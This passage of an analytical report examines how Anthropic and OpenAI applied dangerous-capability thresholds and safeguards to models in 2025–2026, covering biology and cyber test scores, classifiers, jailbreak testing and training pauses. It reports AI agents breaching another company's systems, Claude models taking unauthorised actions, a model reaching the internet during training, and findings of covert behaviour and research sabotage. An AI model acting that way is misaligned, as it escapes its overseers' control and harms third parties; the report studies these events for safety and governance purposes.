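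The two models fell on opposite sides of a published threshold only on the first virology task. They landed in the same zone on every other row and had the same score on the knowledge questions. The troubleshooting questions could not distinguish them because even Sonnet 3.7, an ASL-2 model, had beaten the experts. Anthropic described that test as saturated, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake because the best score any model had achieved was 43.8%, which beat the human baseline but left plenty of room to improve.

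Any argument that the tests decided Opus 4's protections therefore relies heavily on the virology tasks. Opus 4 scored above the upper bar on one task and between the two bars on the other. Taken literally, the first result ruled the capability in, but Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern.

The scoring method is a reason for some caution in interpreting these results. The first task's figure is the best score from five attempts, and the second task's is how often at least one of five attempts succeeds. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one benefits little from the best of several. Anthropic made the same argument about a test of creative biology, where Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Taking the best attempt suits a rule-out test, but it makes 0.83 weak evidence that Opus 4 would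 be reliable for a novice.

It also makes the gap between the models look larger or smaller depending on the task. If attempts at the second task were independent and equally likely to succeed, scores of 0.72 and 0.635 would mean that single attempts succeeded about 22% and 18% of the time. The gap was wide on the first task, where Anthropic attributed the improvement mainly to the design of molecular sequences and less to laboratory protocols.

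Sonnet 4's scores are more awkward for Anthropic because they fell in the zone that called for further evaluation on both tasks. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, which is true, but the same would be true of a model that scored 0.79. The affirmative case that the RSP required depended on the lower threshold, which Sonnet 4 had exceeded. In the activation report, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern. That claim is hard to reconcile with the virology scores, whatever the other tests suggested.

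Anthropic had further evidence. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days, with no fixed threshold for judging them. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

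Together with the planning trial, these judgements can serve as the further evaluation that Sonnet 4's middling scores required. They also give a coherent reason for treating the models differently, since Opus 4 did better on the tests that most resembled an attack and seemed more dangerous to experts. But this reason only compares the two models and doesn't establish the point between them at which protection becomes necessary.

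Anthropic handled ambiguous results differently when it checked whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the standard for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models it tested scored clearly below the rule-out bar. On a fifth, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the bar, and on the sixth a substantial number were. Anthropic noted that models could sometimes find the answers in published literature or recall them from training, and concluded that both models were still far from the threshold. An outside expert who tested Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which makes that conclusion defensible. Still, Anthropic decided that mixed results could not rule out the need for ASL-3, whose protections were ready, but discounted mixed results for ASL-4, whose protections were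 not. Both judgements allowed the launch to go ahead.

### A decision taken before the results

Anthropic's account of the timing weakens the evidence that Opus 4's scores led to its protections. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in advance and to start refining the protections early.

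By this account, over most of the range of possible scores, the tests could change how Anthropic described its decision but not whether it protected the model at launch. Opus 4 would still have launched with the protections if it had scored no higher than Sonnet 3.7 on every test. If it had passed every ASL-3 bar, Anthropic would have described the same protections as required instead of precautionary. Only a result that raised doubts about ASL-4 would have called for something different.

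Three questions still depended on the test results: whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4; whether Sonnet 4 could go without ASL-3, since the earlier decision covered only the most advanced model; and how long Opus 4 would keep its protections, which Anthropic could still withdraw. The finding on Sonnet 4 had the most immediate effect, but it has the least published evidence behind it.

Test results did contribute to the original decision, which Anthropic made one model earlier. Anthropic explained that Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and that the pace of progress suggested later models would soon be near or across the threshold. The company's statements from that time partly confirm this. In the Sonnet 3.7 system card, Anthropic wrote of "a substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3 safeguards and reported significant progress in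 preparing them, but it did not promise to apply them whatever the next tests showed. The evidence that it had firmly decided to do so comes from what it wrote when Opus 4 was ready for release.

If the account is accurate, Anthropic chose the outcome before it had any unclear results to apply a rule to, so the simplest version of the rule-only reading is wrong about the order of events. The RSP did not require Anthropic to choose so early, although the prospect of reaching the threshold may still have given it a reason to prepare.

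Each of the two stated reasons supports a different one of the other readings. A company with a limit on risk would want protections in place before a dangerous model arrives. Wanting to practise on a live product is an engineering motive that would apply even to a harmless model, and it fits a company taking a step it expected to need soon. Either way, Anthropic would have activated the protections after nearly any test result, so an observer who knows of the earlier decision learns almost nothing more from the activation. Most of the evidence about Anthropic's commitments lies in why it made that decision and what it did to prepare.

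In an outside review of eight AI companies' biological tests, Ho and Berg concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the same tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. They took seriously sceptics' objections that written tests do not measure the hands-on skill people acquire in a laboratory and barely address the difficulty of getting access to one. But virologists did not seem to regard hands-on skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to laboratories.

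Ho and Berg argue that the decision was reasonable, but it may have been made for other reasons. They noted that one could call the exact process behind it rather opaque. Their argument also implies, though they did not draw this conclusion, that if the available tests are too weak to rule out the danger, they are an unreliable basis for ruling it out in Sonnet 4, whose virology scores were also inconclusive.

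### Evidence from after the launch

Anthropic left Opus 4's status open in May 2025, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the underlying risk as "uncertain and not yet empirically established". The corrections to Opus 4's system card, listed through September 2025, include no change to the determination, and Karnofsky's account suggests the evidence stayed inconclusive after that. Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Opus 4.1, by August, which probably gave it less reason to settle the question for the older model.

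Researchers elsewhere produced better measurements, and these differ sharply according to whether people worked at a screen or at a laboratory bench.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several language models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is nearer 3.4. On three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

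The results are weak evidence about Opus 4 in particular, because it came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it. Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit on a set of long virology tasks, where novices without models scored 0.58 and those with them scored 0.53. They suspected this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to find it. They described the samples of 8 to 10 people in earlier trials as extremely small. Their own sample sizes were uneven, since ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, though each answered many questions.

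Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of laboratory experiment that written trials substitute for, using harmless materials. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and ran without safety classifiers.

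Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either, although the model group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further at 21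 of the 22 monitored steps.

The top of that range is just under 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had treated as acceptable. Anthropic intended its bounds for real-world uplift and then applied them to the written trial, so a laboratory result is in some ways a better match. But the laboratory figure concerns success at a single task, while Anthropic's concerns the quality of a whole plan, and gains on single tasks can compound. If three independent steps each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated a lower uplift for their own three core tasks, 1.32 with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. A real attempt would involve more steps than they tested, including getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

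The study also had ties to the industry whose products it examined. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers, helped fund it, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with design and operations. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them, so the companies had little opportunity to influence the result.

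This trial makes it look more likely that Opus 4's protections were a false alarm, at least for ordinary novices, but it offers much weaker support for declaring the model safe without them. The participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the RSP's test was close to a worst case, since it concerned what researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could get out of the model.

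## Were comparable models treated alike?

A developer that keeps catastrophic risk below a limit should give equally dangerous models equally strong protection. Anthropic's decision to protect Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently rested partly on expert judgement that outsiders cannot repeat. OpenAI offers more cases to compare. From April 2025, it released a series of models with similar scores on its own tests, but it applied its safeguards for dangerous models to only some of them.

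### ChatGPT agent and o3

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025 and judged it below High in biology. ChatGPT agent, from the same family of models but with more tools, followed in July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent with o3 and other earlier models on four sets of biology questions, using versions trained not to refuse where refusals would have hidden what a model knew.

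| Test | Human mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on five stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Agent and o3 both above it at every stage |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | Average of 40% | Agent no better than earlier models; even GPT-4o above the mark |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Agent scored highest; every model below both marks |
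| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Every model between the two marks |

The agent did not reach any mark that o3 had missed. o3 had looked stronger on the protocol test at its launch, when OpenAI reported a score of 43%, one point above the median expert. OpenAI later lowered that figure after doing more to stop models from looking up the answers.

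The best evidence of a real difference came from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. Eight of its staff tried the agent and found it about as good as o3, but better at tasks that required finding and combining several sources. They gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the ten questions were equally hard, a system no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio had picked questions on which searching would help most, and on 15 virology questions that o3 tended to fail, the agent failed too.

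OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with an unrestricted version. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and found its answers to knowledge questions close to a specialist's. It did worse when it had to use tools, which was the new part of the product. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, whereas the High threshold concerns novices. The model still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

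The only trial with novices produced little sign of uplift. OpenAI's contractor recruited people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes on making anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They took one quiz with ordinary online resources and the other with the agent.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% | 50.5% ± 7.9% | +5.8 points, ± 9.0 |
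| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% | 36.9% ± 9.7% | −0.9 points, ± 12.2 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and those on the differences assume independent groups. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. A bigger limitation is that participants used a pre-release version of the product, and the study was part of OpenAI's safeguard testing. The result is somewhat reassuring about the protected agent but provides little evidence about an unprotected one, which is what the threshold concerns.

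OpenAI acknowledged that none of this was definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold. It justified the rating by arguing that its previous models were "already on the cusp of High capability classification" and that gains that looked minor individually could together take a model over the threshold.

OpenAI applied safeguards along with the rating. It trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on dual-use biology. It also monitored all of the agent's traffic in two stages, with a fast classifier that flagged biology content and a reasoning model that then checked whether a response was safe to show. OpenAI could ban users who persisted, and it offered selected researchers a bounty for universal jailbreaks. On hard prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates, the agent's training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of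 the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not class as High. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set.

### Why the agent and not o3?

The agent's tools are the most natural explanation. SecureBio thought that the agent's skill at gathering sources gave it some new abilities particularly useful to an attacker, and the agent was better than o3 at identifying the easiest ways to do the most harm. This is a reasonable basis for treating the two differently. In OpenAI's own tests, though, o3 also had a browser and scored about the same, which weakens the case.

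Wider access explains less. OpenAI did mention the agent's "broader user reach", but it was comparing the agent with Operator, an earlier browsing tool released as a research preview. The protections it listed in response dealt mainly with malicious web pages and serious mistakes, and had little to do with biological weapons.

The argument from accumulating doubt is harder to dismiss. If capability rises in small steps, some model must be the first to get the protections, and the one before it will always look almost as dangerous. Any developer with a threshold would be open to the same complaint. How the developer then treats the earlier model is more informative. If OpenAI had concluded in July that small gains had brought it to the edge of unacceptable risk, it might have reassessed o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Instead, it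 continued to class o3 as below High in August, when the model was still available.

The safeguards had also only recently become ready. OpenAI said it had worked on them for more than a year, and Nolan reported that in June the company announced it was stepping up its testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, first attacked an earlier version of the safeguards running with o3. It found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI fixed them before launch. So some version of the safeguards existed for o3, at least in testing, but it was not yet good enough to support a claim that it made the product safe.

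This timing resembles Anthropic's and is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI may have had safeguards ready because its framework called for early work on them, or it may have held back the rating until they were ready. The scores don't show which happened, but the two models' scores are close enough that a measured jump in danger is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### GPT-5 and the first High rating in cybersecurity

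After giving the rating to one model, OpenAI extended it to the next ones with little further argument. Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied it to the new flagship's reasoning model in nearly identical words, again without definitive evidence. By February 2026 OpenAI was applying the biological rating routinely. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, received it along with the rest of the GPT-5 series, although every model OpenAI compared on the protocol test still scored below the median expert.

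This consistency is evidence for the rule-only reading. A developer that treated models differently when convenient might have used those protocol scores to exempt a coding product from biological safeguards. But the exemption would not have saved much, because OpenAI had already built the safeguards for other models.

The cybersecurity rating was new, and OpenAI reached it in a more orderly way. OpenAI rates a model High in this area if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that OpenAI found in every severe incident it studied: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. OpenAI gave each skill a test with a "canary threshold."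 Passing all three tests was necessary for a High rating but did not prove that a model deserved one. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he called it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", without mentioning any doubt.

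The model's clearest gain over its predecessors was in simulated attacks on computer networks, where a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Passed, of 15 scenarios | Passed, of the 11 older scenarios | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 9 | 9 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 8 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 12 | 10 | Treated as High |

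On the 11 scenarios OpenAI had used before, the new model passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The rest of its lead came from two of the four scenarios OpenAI added for this launch. Those two successes are still informative, because one required the model to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in, without the hints that earlier models had needed.

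The models scored about the same on the other two tests. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking puzzles. On the test meant to measure consistency, it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. Yet OpenAI had cited inconsistency as an example of why GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of the laboratory's test categories, though it ran the two models with different software.

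Any fixed cutoff will separate some models that are nearly the same, and OpenAI had at least explained what its three cutoffs were for. When it launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI also said it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold soon. It therefore seems that OpenAI was following a rule, and that test results played a larger part in its decision than they had in the protections for Claude Opus 4.

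### The safeguards OpenAI did not apply

The same launch led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rule, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group claimed that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse for a model with High cyber capability. Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

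OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. The company said substitute tests and expert judgement had shown no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

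OpenAI had supplied much of the evidence for this criticism. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and it said the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that it was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it did not regard this as adequate protection against the risks of internal use.

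OpenAI therefore handled two doubts about one model in opposite ways. It could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, so it assumed the model had it and applied the misuse safeguards. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had this ability and did not apply the misalignment safeguards. The misuse safeguards were ready at launch, while OpenAI was still working on the misalignment safeguards. Anthropic had treated its mixed results on Opus 4 similarly.

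OpenAI had reasons for the distinction. It considered misuse the more immediate danger, and its monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to act against its developers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour, along with a greater ability to sabotage research when told to. But judging a danger unlikely is a weaker standard than the one OpenAI applied to hacking. If the watchdog's interpretation is correct, OpenAI did not follow its own rule, which would count against both the rule-only and risk-limit readings.

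California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time over models that had gone rogue.

### Models that OpenAI could not protect after release

A precautionary rating means more monitoring and some dissatisfied customers for a hosted product, but it would probably prevent the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. OpenAI faced this choice between precaution and release on 5 August 2025, between the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, when it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recognised that, after release, the company could neither add protections against attackers who retrained such models nor withdraw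 access.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High after testing versions it had trained to be more dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this with the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model but not build one of this quality from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for answering dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to research biology on the web, using public and internal biology datasets and a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.

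The retrained model scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. It averaged about the same as o3 on SecureBio's four tests. It was much worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, and it could not process images, which matters in a laboratory. The cybersecurity decision was easier because no version completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

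The comparison with o3 is awkward for OpenAI. In July, the company had called its earlier models "on the cusp" of High and given this as a reason to protect the next one. In August, Wallace and colleagues used o3 as the yardstick for a model whose protections any capable attacker could remove, and treated o3 being "below" High as reassurance. Both descriptions can be true, but closeness to the threshold was given as a reason for caution only in July.

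Suppose that an unprotected model at o3's level carries 10 units of risk and an unprotected ChatGPT agent carries 11. If the agent's safeguards stop 80% of misuse, its residual risk falls to 2.2, while an open model at o3's level stays at 10. A developer with a risk limit could release the open model and still need safeguards on the agent only if its limit was at least 10 but below 11. OpenAI might have had a limit in that narrow range. A capability trigger explains the same pattern more easily, because a model just below the threshold doesn't need safeguards.

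In OpenAI's defence, its ratings follow the order of the scores. It treated no model at or below o3's level as High, and it applied safeguards to the agent and GPT-5, which scored higher. It also gave gpt-oss a harsher test than a hosted model needs. The agent's main advantage over o3 was its skill at searching, and Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss in that skill to find out what capability an attacker could add.

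The test had limits, which they acknowledged. Their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Some scores were so noisy that it was hard to tell whether two models were comparable. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's initial training, a protection that might have lasted after release. It seems to have done little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

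OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the experts had marked as highly urgent.

So OpenAI resolved doubt differently when precaution would probably have blocked a release. It added protections to the agent on weak evidence of danger, but released gpt-oss without them on imperfect evidence of safety. This does not show that OpenAI distorted its judgement to release the model, because it produced far more evidence of safety for gpt-oss than the agent's rating had required. A developer governed by a risk limit would also have had reason to demand more certainty for gpt-oss than for a hosted model, since it could not correct a mistake after release.

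### Other developers

Comparisons between companies are less exact because each one runs its own tests against its own definitions. The human benchmarks can also change, even within one company. In July 2025, OpenAI compared its models with an average human score of 40% on the 350-question virology test. In February 2026, it used a median specialist score of 22.1% on a test it described in the same terms.

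Claude Opus 4 and o3 are the most useful pair to compare. They came out about a month apart, and only Opus 4 launched with its developer's stronger biological protections. OpenAI's older baseline for uplift should, if anything, have made o3 easier to classify as dangerous. If the two companies had shared a risk threshold, o3's virology results would have made it a strong candidate for similar protections. But Anthropic relied heavily on a two-day planning trial for its decision, and a high score on virology questions cannot show how o3 would have done in such a trial.

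Google DeepMind's precautionary safeguards made it the third company in 2025 to respond to similar doubts in a similar way, each under its own separately written policy. The companies could have done so because they shared a view of the danger, but their decisions were not independent, so the third decision is weaker evidence than the first.

Other developers released capable models with far less protection. The gpt-oss tests included three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Like OpenAI's own models, all three beat most experts on hands-on knowledge but fell short of them on laboratory protocols. They had some training to refuse, since OpenAI needed jailbreaks to get answers to its most dangerous questions, but that training gave little protection because the weights were public. OpenAI did not retrain the three models or give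 them its browsing tools, so they may be more capable than their scores suggest.

OpenAI also used these models to justify its own release. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier launches to how much gpt-oss would add to the models attackers could already download. SecureBio had compared the retrained gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model and found it generally ahead. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work. OpenAI found in its own tests that they performed close to gpt-oss, and concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A month earlier, with only DeepSeek's model for comparison, the release would have looked like a larger step.

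Wallace and colleagues warned that this reasoning could allow a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, to reach High or even Critical capability without any single release standing out. They concluded that developers should consider absolute risk too. OpenAI had made much the same argument about its hosted models three weeks earlier, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High because small gains in capability add up.

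## What did the protections cost, and have they held back a model?

The burden that protections place on companies is better evidence that thresholds bind than the announcement of those protections. In 2025 the burden on Anthropic and OpenAI was mainly computing power, engineering time and irritated customers. In 2026 they also gave up time by stopping training runs, postponing others and shelving a release. Only one of those steps, OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, began because a company could not show that a model was below a threshold.

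### The price of a classifier

Anthropic had measured the cost of its classifiers before it had to use them on Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) described how to train a pair of them. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate examples of each. One classifier reads what the user types. The other reads the model's answer and estimates, after each word or piece of a word, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the answer stops.

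Running both classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to answer users. It also raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. Some of those refusals were probably correct, so the figure may overstate the harm to honest users. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without them.

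Whether 23.7% is a lot depends on the business. Suppose a company spends 40 cents of every dollar of revenue on running its models. Passing all its traffic through the classifiers would cost another 9.5 cents. A company that thought its model harmless would not pay that for long, but it could pay it without delaying a launch.

Sharma and colleagues got their best evidence of strength from an earlier version that refused far more requests than later ones did. They invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and estimated that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The low refusal figure comes from a newer version, built to block information on chemical weapons, which they tested with automated attacks. So the system that people had failed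 to break was not the one practical enough to sell. Opus 4 used neither system, and its classifiers may have been more or less burdensome.

Anthropic kept looking for savings. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) described a successor as efficient enough for production. It was built partly from probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Cheaper protection is good for safety, but it weakens the evidence from later activations, because switching on an inexpensive classifier in 2026 shows less commitment than paying more for one in 2025.

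The protections also inconvenience customers, who have complained. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Developers can reduce the inconvenience by exempting users they have vetted, as OpenAI planned to do for some biology researchers in 2025. Exemptions help most in biology, where filters do the most commercial damage because working biologists ask many harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

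The burden of security is harder to measure. Guarding a model's weights takes engineers' time and slows researchers who need to use the weights, and neither effect appears on a customer's bill.

Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 launch gives no reason to think that the protections delayed it, since they were ready when the model was. OpenAI had to fix seven universal jailbreaks before launching ChatGPT agent, which could have delayed the release, but only someone who knew the original schedule could tell. The events of 2026 give outsiders more evidence.

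### Six interruptions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their own work at least six times in the second half of 2026, for different reasons.

| Step | What prompted it | What stopped | Length | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Astra work below a new security standard; parts of the release | At most 27 days before rollout; longer for advanced cyber features | OpenAI |
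| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
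| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Planned October release | Open-ended | OpenAI, through the press |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for the next model | Initial training of that model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic |

Every length in the table comes from the company concerned or from dates it published. Outsiders have confirmed very little of this independently.

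### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches Critical for cyber capability if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

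This conclusion was more burdensome than a High rating, because OpenAI requires safeguards against a Critical model during development too. The company therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, in both training and testing.

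OpenAI paused work while it was still unsure, which was more than its framework strictly required. This was a precautionary activation like the one for ChatGPT agent, except that it affected work inside the lab.

OpenAI resolved the doubt in less than four weeks, announcing on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

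Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 lasted far longer, probably because testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine but cannot run the equivalent test in biology. Developers may therefore confirm or drop precautionary ratings much faster in cybersecurity than in biology.

The threshold delayed Astra's general release by at most 27 days, the time between the Critical assessment and the start of the rollout. AFP (2026), in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks, but did not give the release date it had originally planned. If it had planned to launch in late August, the delay was about a week.

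Customers who wanted the model for security work had to wait longer, because OpenAI first opened the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers. Defensive users were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before it continued, while for developers using OpenAI's API the task would stop. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

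Monitoring also raised OpenAI's computing bill. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a trained model) it covered. Monitoring half of all inference would therefore raise the total inference bill by about 10%. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a spokesperson said that customers would not pay this directly, so the cost would come out of OpenAI's margins.

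OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain would have come from ordinary progress in training, so nobody outside the company can say how much came from the extra weeks.

Astra is difficult to use as evidence mainly because OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. In July its agents had broken into another company's systems, and in its August post OpenAI named both that breach and the preliminary findings on Astra as reasons for raising its standards. Some of the measures clearly resulted from the threshold. The 7 August pause and the restrictions on cyber features applied to Astra by name, and OpenAI tied one new requirement, to monitor all of Astra's work with tools, to the 7 August finding. But a company whose agents had just escaped would have wanted tighter security around a model that was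 better at hacking, even without a Preparedness Framework. The threshold probably added to the delay, but it is unclear by how much.

### Pauses after models broke out

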